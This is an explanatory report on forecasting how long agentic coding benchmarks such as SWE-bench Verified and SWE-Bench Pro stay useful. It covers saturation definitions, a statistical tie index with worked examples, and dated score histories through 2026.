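# Forecasting how long coding benchmarks stay useful from past saturation trajectories

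## Coding benchmarks and why their usefulness runs out

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers give to AI models to measure and compare how well they program. The kind that now matters most is the agentic coding benchmark, in which a model works on each task over many steps with tools such as a command line (a "shell") and a file editor. Automated tests grade most of the results. AI companies quote the scores when they release a model, and some also use them as evidence about whether a release is safe.

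A coding benchmark is useful for a limited time. At first, almost every model fails almost every task. Later, the best models pass nearly every task that can be passed, and their scores no longer separate them. The useful life of a benchmark is the time from its release until it stops serving a stated purpose, such as telling the strongest models apart. It can be short. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had released eighteen months earlier. The score histories of older benchmarks and the rising difficulty of their successors give some basis for estimating how long a current benchmark will stay useful.

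### One task from start to finish

Many current coding benchmarks derive from SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers share and maintain code. Users of a project there report bugs in short texts called issues, and programmers respond with pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

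One SWE-bench task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives it as an example of a sound task. When a user passes the text "(2*x)/(x-1)" to the function `kernS`, Python stops with an error because the function reads the variable `kern` before giving it a value. The model receives the issue text and SymPy's whole repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the repair, but it can't see the tests.

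The model now has to find the function, work out when the variable has no value, and write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and lines to add. One repair is to run the failing line only where the code has already set the variable. A grading program then applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human programmer's repair and passed after it. Here, the test checks that `kernS` turns the text into the expression 2*x/(x-1). The second group passed both before and after the repair, and is there to catch damage to the rest of the library. The model gets credit only if every test in both groups passes.

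A nearly correct patch gets no credit. Jimenez and colleagues describe a model's attempt to fix an issue in Sphinx, a documentation generator, where one heading was formatted wrongly when a certain setting was on. The model edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the setting were always on. The patch failed a test that ran with the setting off, so it scored the same as a blank patch.

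Much of the work in SWE-bench is finding where to edit. The average issue is 195 words long, and the average repository has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human-written fix changes an average of about 33 lines.

### Scaffolds, percentages and the frontier score

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the scaffold, gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the output and stops it when a budget runs out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, describes a simple scaffold in *SWE-bench Verified*. The model takes one action at a time, and after each one it sees the result and a reminder of its remaining budget. It has a shell and two tools for changing files. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes each project's later history, because the model could otherwise look up the human fix.

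Scaffolds can change a score a great deal. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 solved 2.7% with an early scaffold that only fetched files for it and 28.3% with a better one, according to OpenAI. The differences are usually smaller. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites a rise from 62.3% to 70.2% for Claude 3.7 with a custom scaffold. Still, a published score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so a jump in a benchmark's history may have little to do with a better model. SWE-bench's website has a separate table for comparing models alone, in which every model runs in the same minimal scaffold.

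A model's score is the share of tasks it passes. When SWE-bench appeared, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the 2,294 tasks, or 45 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had screened for faults, each task is worth 0.2 percentage points.

Forecasts mostly predict the frontier score, the best score any model has reached by a given date. If three successive models score 40%, 55% and 50%, the frontier score goes 40%, 55%, 55%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses this running maximum over all models for its histories of 14 benchmarks. Because a running maximum never falls, an increase from one lucky run, or from one run with an unusually good scaffold, is permanent.

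### Why frontier scores trace an S-curve

Frontier scores tend to rise slowly, then fast, then slowly again towards a ceiling, mainly because of how task difficulty is distributed. Ten invented tasks are enough to show this. Suppose a laboratory releases ten models at equal intervals, with abilities of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and a model passes every sound task whose difficulty is no greater than its ability.

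| Task | Difficulty | First model to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a misspelled option name | 2.0 | 2 |
| Set a variable before its first use | 3.5 | 4 |
| Handle an empty list | 4.2 | 5 |
| Fix a rounding error in a date | 4.6 | 5 |
| Add a missing case to a parser | 5.1 | 6 |
| Repair a cache that two files share | 5.4 | 6 |
| Keep accented letters through an export | 5.8 | 6 |
| Trace a wrong total through three modules | 6.5 | 7 |
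| Remove a timing bug between two processes | 7.8 | 8 |
| Faulty: the tests look for a function name that the issue never gives | none | none |

The ten models score 0, 10, 10, 20, 40, 70, 80, 90, 90 and 90%. Ability rose by the same amount from each model to the next, but the sixth model gained 30 points and the last two gained none. Anyone who saw only the scores might conclude that progress had stopped at the eighth model. Differences in ability can also be missed at the low end, where the second and third models tie.

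A real model usually has some chance of solving a task a little beyond its level and some chance of failing an easier one, which rounds off the corners of the curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes the same three regimes and concludes that models can only be compared in the middle one. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* roughly estimates how much precision is lost outside it. In its simple model of a hard mathematics benchmark, a score of 50% determines a model's general ability to within 0.75 points on Epoch AI's ability scale, while a score of 95% determines it only to within 4. The essay warns that its curves are crude, especially towards the ends of the range, but it is hardly in doubt that precision falls as scores approach the top.

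The steep part of the curve lasts longer when the builders spread task difficulty more widely. If the tasks are all about equally hard, the benchmark separates models near that level very well, but the best models' scores rise quickly. A wide spread leaves few tasks at any one level, so small differences between models are hard to tell from noise. SWE-bench Verified is closer to the narrow case. The programmers who screened it judged that 39% of its tasks would take an experienced engineer under 15 minutes and another 52% between 15 minutes and an hour; only three of the 500 would take more than four hours. These estimates are loose. Brand and Denain report that engineers who did four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

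The invented example also assumes that ability rises steadily, which forecasters have to justify for real benchmarks. The tasks determine how scores rise with ability, but how scores rise over time also depends on how fast laboratories improve their models. If laboratories speed up, the benchmark saturates sooner than the earlier part of the curve suggests.

### How usefulness ends

The invented benchmark stopped being useful in the most familiar way, when scores reached the ceiling. The same happened to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short, self-contained problems, where the top systems now have nearly identical scores. Systems can also tie well below the ceiling. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined the ten best systems on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in September 2026. The ten scored within 3.6 points of one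 another and no pair differed by more than chance could explain, although each system still failed about a fifth of the tasks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a tie far below the ceiling "stagnation" and reserve "saturation" for ties close to it.

Leaked answers end a benchmark's usefulness less visibly. The issues and fixes behind SWE-bench are public, and models learn from public code. OpenAI found in early 2026 that every leading model it tested could reproduce the human fix, or exact details of the issue, for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Leaks raise scores, so the curve can look normal while it becomes a worse measure of programming ability.

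Tests that reject correct solutions, as in the tenth invented task, lower the maximum achievable score, and tests that check too little raise scores by accepting wrong solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, to replace SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken and withdrew the recommendation.

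Finally, a benchmark may be replaced by one that is better, or at least looks better at the time. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a public dashboard of AI progress, and its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains its move to SWE-Bench Pro as scores on the older benchmark neared their limit. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents that laboratories publish with their main models, and found that the last one to report SWE-bench Verified dates from April 2026. When laboratories stop running a benchmark, its record of scores ends, even if scores could still have risen.

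These causes overlap. By February 2026 the record on SWE-bench Verified had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI attributed part of the remaining failures to bad tests and part of the recent gains to leaks. A forecast of when the record would reach 95% might have fit the past scores well and still have overestimated how long the benchmark would be useful to OpenAI.

### Who needs such a forecast

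Benchmark builders have to decide when to start on a successor and how hard to make it. Both choices depend on where the frontier will be when the benchmark is finished, and building one is slow. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 programmers screened 1,699 tasks, with three separate judgements on each. Harder tasks cost far more. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) estimates that timing two people on each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars. It also warns that a benchmark may be used up before it is finished, which is plausible because the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A team that sets its tasks at today's frontier and needs most of a year to build them may publish a benchmark with little of its period of fast score gains left.

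The stakes are higher for laboratories because some of their safety rules rely on these scores. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, used SWE-bench Verified as one of several measures of how far a model can act on its own. A low score on such a measure supports the claim that a model cannot yet do some worrying kind of work, but a score near the ceiling does not. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 passed over 80% of METR's tasks, and METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with an upper limit of 60 hours, which is too high to rule out much.

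Anthropic ran into this problem with the same model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of its tests of autonomous work had already reached their limits when it had to judge whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. A laboratory that could predict a year ahead which of its tests would reach their limits would have time to commission harder tasks or gather more convincing evidence than a staff survey.

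Forecasters of AI progress need to know which benchmarks will still be useful when their predictions resolve. A question about the top score on a nearly saturated benchmark won't provide much information, whatever the answer. No single benchmark covers a long trend, so forecasters have to link results from successive benchmarks. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) finds that coding benchmarks cover distinct ranges of difficulty, with the easier ones nearing saturation for later models, so this is possible in principle. But enough of the same models must have been tested on both benchmarks while both could still distinguish between them. In practice, the overlap is limited. By Dong and colleagues' count, only a third of the agentic results in a typical model card are comparable with those the same laboratory reported for its previous main model.

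## Deciding when a benchmark counts as used up

To forecast how long a benchmark will stay useful, a forecaster has to choose the event that ends its useful life. This could be when models reach a fixed score such as 90%, the human baseline, or the effective ceiling (the highest score a fully capable model could earn with valid solutions); when the top models are statistically tied; or when an organisation that used the benchmark formally retires it. On a single benchmark these events can be many months apart, and some may never happen. The right choice depends on what the benchmark is for. A company choosing between two strong models needs to know when their scores will tie. A safety team that treats low scores as evidence of what a model cannot do cares more about when scores get high, whether or not the top models are tied.

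### Fixed scores and human baselines

A fixed score is the easiest end point to check, and a curve fitted to past scores directly predicts when models will reach it. But the same percentage means different things on different benchmarks. A gap between 90% and 92% shows a clear difference between two models on a test of 5,000 tasks, but could easily be due to chance on a test of 500. If faulty tests make 15% of the tasks impossible to pass, no model can reach 90%.

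SWE-bench Verified shows that a fixed score can be a poor sign of when a benchmark stops being useful. The 15 people who answered *When will models hit 90% on SWE-Bench (Verified Version)* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, put the date at 7 January 2026. The record was still 80.9% when OpenAI stopped using the benchmark on 23 February 2026, and it passed 90% only later. Anyone who took 90% as the end of the benchmark's useful life would have kept counting it as useful for some time after a major user had abandoned it.

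The human baseline has a more obvious meaning, because it bears on whether models can do programmers' work, but it depends heavily on how people are tested. Anthropic gives job applicants a difficult take-home exam with a two-hour limit. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model scored higher within that limit than any applicant ever had, using a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. With no time limit, it only matched the best applicant. On SWE-bench the baseline is even less clear. Its tasks come from problems that human programmers had already solved, so in one sense the human score is 100%, but an engineer new to the project with an hour per task would score much lower.

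Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition of saturation, partly because good baselines are often missing. They also point out that models can pass the human level and still differ measurably from one another, so the benchmark can still rank them.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than human programmers have to meet. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They would have rejected roughly half of them, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. The agents that wrote the patches dated from mid-2024 to mid-to-late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback as a human would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on the models' abilities. Still, a model could match a human score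 on the tests well before maintainers would accept its work as often as a human's.

### Ceilings and retirement

The effective ceiling is in principle a better end point than any round number, because once a model reaches it, the remaining failures provide no information about ability. But someone has to estimate the ceiling, usually by auditing the tasks, and audits tend to come late and disagree. OpenAI estimated that 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that found 15 to 24% unsolvable. Scores can also rise past the ceiling, because a model may remember a leaked solution to a task it couldn't otherwise solve. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

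Formal retirement is easy to record because it has an exact date. Going by OpenAI's decision, SWE-bench Verified was useful from 13 August 2024 to 23 February 2026. Epoch AI, however, kept the benchmark on its site with the label "Flawed". The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June, before OpenAI published its audit. A forecast of retirement therefore has to name the organisation whose decision it predicts.

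A forecast of retirement also has to allow for causes that have little to do with scores, such as whether anyone has paid for an audit. A good replacement may speed up retirement, but OpenAI gave up SWE-Bench Pro without recommending one. Retirement is the right end point for someone who maintains a dashboard and needs to know whether new results will keep appearing, but it is a poor guide to when the results stopped being informative, which may have been much earlier.

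### Measuring a tie

For anyone choosing among the strongest models, a benchmark's natural end point is the date when their scores stop differing by more than chance. Unlike retirement, a tie can be undone if a single new model pulls ahead. Akhtar and colleagues cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a benchmark where models clustered below the ceiling until a new kind of model scored higher. A forecaster who uses a tie as the end point should probably require it to last, for instance through three quarterly checks in a row.

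Akhtar and colleagues measured ties across 60 text-only benchmarks. They found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and selected those that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring rules and a usable leaderboard. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, design and top five scores. Only a few of the 60 test programming, including HumanEval, LiveCodeBench, SWE-bench and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks on a command line. Most of the rest test knowledge, reasoning or language, so applying the findings to agentic coding benchmarks requires some caution.

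Saturation (a tie near the ceiling) and stagnation (a tie well below it) both require a tie. To put a number on the tie, they compare the gap between the best model and the k-th best with the amount of noise expected in that gap:

SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + sₖ(1 − sₖ)/n^α )

R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

s₁ and sₖ are the two scores written as fractions, n is the number of tasks, and SE is the standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. The saturation index, S, is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with SE and close to 0 when it is large. The researchers call S low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9 and very high above that. They set k at 5 because most of the leaderboards had five to seven recent strong models.

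The exponent α sets the effective number of tasks in the formula. With α = 1, every task counts, and SE is the textbook standard error for the difference between two independent percentages. The researchers use 0.5 by default, which takes the square root of the number of tasks, so 500 tasks count as about 22. They chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen test items to hundreds of thousands, and with α = 1 the SE on the largest would be so small that they would almost never be classified as saturated. The default is a practical compromise and isn't derived from how scores vary.

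The index also covers only half of the definition. It has no term for the distance to the ceiling, since the researchers use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets an S of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, a case Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. A high S is therefore evidence that the top models are tied, and a forecaster has to check separately whether scores can still rise.

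### What Akhtar and colleagues found

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. Average S was 0.51 in the younger group and 0.60 in the older one. The trend with age is weak and not statistically significant. The high share among young benchmarks may matter more to a forecaster, because it suggests that much of the risk of saturation falls in a benchmark's first two years.

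The researchers also fitted a regression that combined age and test-set size with seven other kinds of properties, including popularity, answer format and known faults. Age and size were the most consistently associated with S, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The regression accounts for 88% of the variation in S, but a regression with this many terms can fit 60 data points closely and still predict new benchmarks badly.

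The result for size needs a further discount because the formula for S includes n. If two benchmarks have the same top scores and one has 16 times as many tasks, the larger one has half the standard error at the default α, twice the R, and a lower S. Some of the association is therefore arithmetic, and the finding is weak evidence that models take longer to master a larger benchmark. The practical advice still holds, because a larger test can detect smaller differences.

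Keeping the test questions private did not clearly protect benchmarks from saturation. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably conclude that builders should not rely on secrecy alone, but the sample had only four private benchmarks and 56 public ones. If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, we would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two. Four cases are too few to detect that difference reliably, so it is still unclear whether secrecy helps.

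Two other supposed safeguards against saturation did no better. Benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as those with fixed choices, and multilingual benchmarks looked more durable mainly because they were younger, averaging 33 months old compared with 49 for the others. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the researchers warn that age may still be distorting the comparison.

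All these figures come from one reading of each leaderboard. They show how many benchmarks had tied leaders at the time, but not when each tie began or how long it lasted. Some leaderboards also lacked the newest models, which could hide a tie or create one.

### One leaderboard, several answers

Anthropic's late-2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 has the scores needed to work through the index on SWE-bench Verified: 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, 77.9% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 76.3% for GPT-5.1 and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. If the two versions of GPT-5.1 count as one model, Gemini 3 Pro is fourth.

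The first and fourth scores are 0.809 and 0.762, a gap of 0.047. Their s(1 − s) terms are 0.1545 and 0.1814, which add up to 0.3359. With α = 0.5, the effective number of tasks is 500^0.5 = 22.4, so the standard error of the gap is SE = √(0.3359/22.4) = 0.123. Then R = 0.047/0.123 = 0.38 and S = exp(−R²) = exp(−0.147) = 0.86, which is high saturation.

At α = 1, all 500 tasks count. SE falls to √(0.3359/500) = 0.0259, R rises to 1.81, and S = exp(−3.29) = 0.04, which is low. With the same scores, the benchmark has gone from nearly used up to apparently healthy.

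A conventional 95% test treats two models as tied if R is at most 1.96, so the models are tied at both values of α. The low S at α = 1 is misleading because S drops below 0.3 once R exceeds about 1.1. When R is between about 1.1 and 1.96, S indicates low saturation even though the test cannot separate the models.

The choice of the last model in the comparison also matters. The next score in Anthropic's table is 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1, which becomes the fifth score if the two versions of GPT-5.1 count as one model.

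| Last model compared | Gap in points | S at α = 0.5 | S at α = 1 | R at α = 1 | 95% test at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (77.2%) | 3.7 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 1.44 | tied |
| Gemini 3 Pro (76.2%) | 4.7 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 1.81 | tied |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (74.5%) | 6.4 | 0.77 | 0.003 | 2.44 | different |

With k = 5, the result of the 95% test depends on whether a forecaster counts GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as one model or two. The forecaster could easily make that choice without noticing that it determines the result.

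Even the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro is uncertain. The formula treats the two scores as independent, but both models attempted the same 500 tasks and probably failed many of the same ones. A paired test uses only the tasks that one model passed and the other failed. The 4.7-point gap is about 24 tasks, which would be significant if the models disagreed on fewer than roughly 140. This seems quite possible, since each model passed more than three quarters of the tasks. The published totals aren't enough to check this, because a paired test needs the results for each task.

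Setting α = 1 matches the textbook formula but fits badly with the researchers' categories. The top five models on Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, score between 98.2% and 99.2%, and few people would dispute that this benchmark is used up. Its S is 0.92 at the default α of 0.5 but would be 0.14, or low, at α = 1. The default has the opposite fault. The top five on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 hard questions, are spread over 11.4 points, yet R is only 1.23 at the default, and the leaders would count as tied in a 95% test. At α = 1, R is about 8.7.

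Akhtar and colleagues found in sensitivity checks that the order of the 60 benchmarks changes little, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between S at α = 0.5 and at α = 1. But only 11 of the 60 (18.3%) keep the same category, and changing k from 5 to 3 leaves only 48.3% in the same category. The index is thus fairly good for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated. It is much weaker for deciding whether a given benchmark has passed the threshold for being used up, which a forecast of remaining useful life requires.

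In late 2025, how close SWE-bench Verified was to being used up depended on the definition. Its top score was nine points short of 90%, its leaders were tied or not depending on the test and on who counted as a leader, and OpenAI would retire it about three months later. The definition can shift the estimated end date by more than any refinement of the forecasting method would, so it makes sense to choose the definition before looking at the curve. Where the purpose does not clearly favour one end point, running the forecast under two or three of them shows how much depends on the choice.

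### Benchmarks that still rank weaker models

All these end points concern the strongest models, and a benchmark that no longer separates them may still separate weaker ones. Two small models that score 40% and 55% on 500 tasks differ by almost five standard errors at α = 1. A company that wants a cheap model to run on its own computers could therefore keep using SWE-bench Verified long after it stopped separating the strongest models, as long as leaked answers have not helped one candidate more than the other.

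A benchmark that no longer shows differences in skill between models can still be used to compare their cost. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, at a medium effort setting, matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens, the units of text users pay for. A forecast should specify which group of models and which use it covers, since a benchmark that is used up for one buyer may still be useful to another.

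### Writing a question that can be resolved

Once the end point is fixed, the forecaster has to word the question so that two people reading the same results would give the same answer. The title of Metaculus' *When will models hit 75% on SWE-Bench* (2024) needed an edit to specify the Verified version, because it could also have meant the original 2,294 tasks. The name "SWE-bench Verified" is still somewhat ambiguous, because Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks. Epoch AI also upgraded its scaffold significantly in February 2026, so its scores from before and after the upgrade are not strictly comparable.

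The wording also has to cover the scaffold and the computing environment. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that tight memory limits alone could shift results by up to 13%. With more generous limits, it measured Gemini 3 Pro at 56.7%, compared with the 54.2% Google had reported. romeodean (2024) limited the question *What will be the best score on the SWE-Bench (unassisted) benchmark* to one category of the leaderboard. CAIS addresses these differences by testing every model in the same setup.

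The prediction-market question *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* is a good model for the remaining details. It resolves using results from AI Digest, which runs forecasting surveys. Its rules assign a score exactly on a boundary to the higher range and define which AI systems count. It ends on 31 December 2025, whereas Metaculus's 90% question stays open until the end of 2061, probably decades after people stop running the benchmark.

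The following template fills in each item as a forecaster might have done in late 2025.

| Item | Example wording |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version | SWE-bench Verified, all 500 tasks, as released on 13 August 2024 |
| Scaffold rule | Only runs in the shared minimal scaffold on the benchmark's website, with one attempt per task |
| Threshold | A score of 85.0% or higher |
| Source | The benchmark website's own results table; if updates stop, the last published version decides |
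| Date | Results published by 31 December 2026, 23:59 UTC |

Written as a single question, this becomes "Will any model score at least 85.0% on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task in the shared minimal scaffold, according to the benchmark's website by 31 December 2026?" For a tie, the threshold line would instead list k, the statistical test, its α if it has one, the rule for counting versions of the same model, and how long the tie must last.

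## Collecting the score histories of past benchmarks and their successors

After choosing an end point, a forecaster needs to collect dated scores from earlier benchmarks. Company announcements, leaderboards and tracker sites often give different dates, setups or even benchmarks for the same score. The table gives the highest known score on each benchmark at its release and at later dates. Months are approximate and run from the benchmark's release to the first listed model at or above each level. Where few scores are listed, a model may have reached the level earlier. A dash means no listed score reached the level.

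| Benchmark | Released | Opening frontier score | Later scores | Months to 50 / 80 / 90% | How it ended, or its state in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Jul 2021 | 28.8% | 67.0% (Mar 2023), 84.9% (Mar 2024), 90.2% (May 2024) | 20 / 32 / 34 | Top models tied near the ceiling |
| SWE-bench, all 2,294 tasks | Oct 2023 | 1.96% | 20% (Aug 2024) | – / – / – | Laboratories moved to Verified |
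| LiveCodeBench | Mar 2024 | Depends on the problems chosen | No single series | – / – / – | Rolling set of problems |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aug 2024 | 33.2% | 49.0% (Oct 2024), 62.3% (Feb 2025), 74.9% (Aug 2025), 80.9% (Nov 2025), 93.9% (Apr 2026), 95.5% (Jun 2026) | 6 / 15 / 20 | OpenAI dropped it in Feb 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 1.0 | May 2025 | 43.2% | 52% (Jun 2025) | 1 / – / – | Replaced in Nov 2025 |
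| SWE-Bench Pro | Sep 2025 | 23.3% | 51.6% (Nov 2025), 57.7% (Mar 2026), 77.8% (Apr 2026), 80.3% (Jun 2026), 81.2% (Sep 2026) | 2 / 8 / – | OpenAI withdrew its support; Anthropic still reports it |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Nov 2025 | Under 50% by design | 54.2% (Nov 2025), 81.8% (Mar 2026), 82.0% (Apr 2026) | Under 1 / 4 / – | Replaced in May 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | May 2026 | 83.4% | 88.0% (Jun 2026) | 0 / 0 / – | Replaced in Jul 2026 |
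| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 0% fully solved | None on the same measure | – / – / – | In use |
| DeepSWE | By Jun 2026 | 70% | 67.4% for one newer model on v1.1 (Sep 2026) | 0 / – / – | In use |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Jul 2026 | 34.4% | 42.7% (Jul 2026) | – / – / – | Replaced in Aug 2026 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Aug 2026 | 53.9% | 58.2% and 64.8% (Sep 2026) | 0 / – / – | In use |

The HumanEval scores are those that developers announced for their models, using single attempts without a scaffold. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming contests, and each of its scores covers problems from a chosen span of dates. Scores from different spans are effectively from different tests, so they don't form one history.

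Benchmarks' opening scores range from under 2% to over 80%. A benchmark that opens at 70% starts past most of the steep middle section of its score curve, however hard its tasks look to a human programmer. The opening score may matter as much as the speed of progress in forecasting a benchmark's remaining life.

### SWE-bench Verified: a slow stretch, then a jump

The best score on SWE-bench Verified at its release was 33.2%, from GPT-4o in an open-source scaffold. A year later GPT-5 reached 74.9%, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. Progress then slowed. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025, and no model scored higher for more than four months. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 80.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 80.6%.

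OpenAI counts six months for the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, ending with its own announcement in February 2026. Measured by model release dates, the rise took less than four months, and the record then stayed at 80.9%.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%, which lowered the failure rate from 19.1% to 6.1% in a single step. Before then, scores had seemed to be near a ceiling, because three strong models were within 0.3 points of one another and OpenAI had found faulty tests. The new score is an average of five runs on the 500-task set at maximum reasoning effort, so one lucky run can't explain it. Leaked answers are a more serious worry, but when Anthropic removed the tasks its detector flagged as possibly memorised, the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

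A February estimate that put the ceiling at 81% would have been badly wrong by April. The plateau reflected both the tasks and the models available at the time.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers. Its first public model of that class, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026. R&D World (2026) gives scores of 95.0% for Fable 5 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Between April and June, the best publicly available Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, scored 87.6% and 88.6%. Scores therefore passed 90% after 20 months for someone tracking what laboratories can build, and after 22 months for someone choosing a model to buy.

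R&D World credits the June scores to Anthropic's system card for the two models, published two months after the last such card in Dong and colleagues' sample. By September, Anthropic had dropped the benchmark from its results too. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports SWE-Bench Pro and two other SWE-bench variants, but not Verified.

### SWE-Bench Pro: 57 points in eight months

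Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025. OpenAI reports that scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The dated scores show that the rise came in two bursts with a slow stretch between them.

The record reached 51.6% in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of 28 points in about two months. The next six points took until March 2026, when GPT-5.4 reached 57.7%. Backlist's *Claude Opus 4.8 scores 58% on DeepSWE Bench, Pass@1*, a weak source that reposts claims from social media, lists GPT-5.2 at 55.6% and GPT-5.3 Codex at 56.8% in between. Mythos Preview then added 20 points, and Mythos 5 brought the record to 80.3% in June. Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% in September, less than a point higher.

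Some of the gain in the first two months may have little to do with better models. GPT-5 set the opening score of 23.3%, and CAIS found that GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, than in a plain command-line scaffold. That difference is almost as large as the whole two-month gain, though the comparison isn't exact because Scale AI used a third scaffold. If the opening score was that far below what GPT-5 could do, a curve fitted from it would make progress look much faster than it was.

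The April jump also needs careful interpretation. *How good is Mythos?* estimates that Mythos Preview was roughly three months ahead of the trend on SWE-Bench Pro, but only a month or two ahead on many other high-quality benchmarks. There is meaningful uncertainty in the SWE-Bench Pro estimate, and some concern about memorisation. A forecast made in March of when scores would reach 75% could therefore have been three months late even if the trend had been fitted correctly.

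The same model produced the April jump on both benchmarks, so their histories are not independent evidence that scores can jump after a plateau. A forecaster who treats every row of the table as a separate case will be overconfident, because the effective number of cases is smaller than the number of benchmarks, perhaps much smaller for benchmarks in use during the same months.

### From single functions to work lasting hours

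In HumanEval, the model writes one short function from a written description. In SWE-bench, it must find and repair a fault in a large repository. SWE-Bench Pro moved to changes across several files and added tasks in Go, TypeScript and JavaScript.

Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 tasks in five languages. People wrote new problems and tests for it. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, its solutions need around 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-Bench Pro, while its prompts are shorter. In one task, the model must extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item of a list, and must work out for itself which parts of the language this affects.

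Meta released the original ProgramBench in May 2026. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the model receives a compiled program it can run but not read, along with the documentation, and has to write a whole new program that behaves the same way. The model has no internet access and may take up to a thousand steps and six hours. The 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, which processes audio and video, and the database SQLite. The documentation doesn't describe everything, so the model has to experiment. Four leading agents spent between 23% and 34% of their actions probing the original program.

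Some tasks are longer still. FrontierSWE v2, a set of 34 engineering and research projects by the company Proximal, includes translating a physics package from Fortran to Rust. Anthropic reports that the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task. Fable 5.1 scored highest among the models Proximal tested, averaging 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. In June, Terminal-Bench (2026) introduced single-task challenges that would each have taken a team of experts months.

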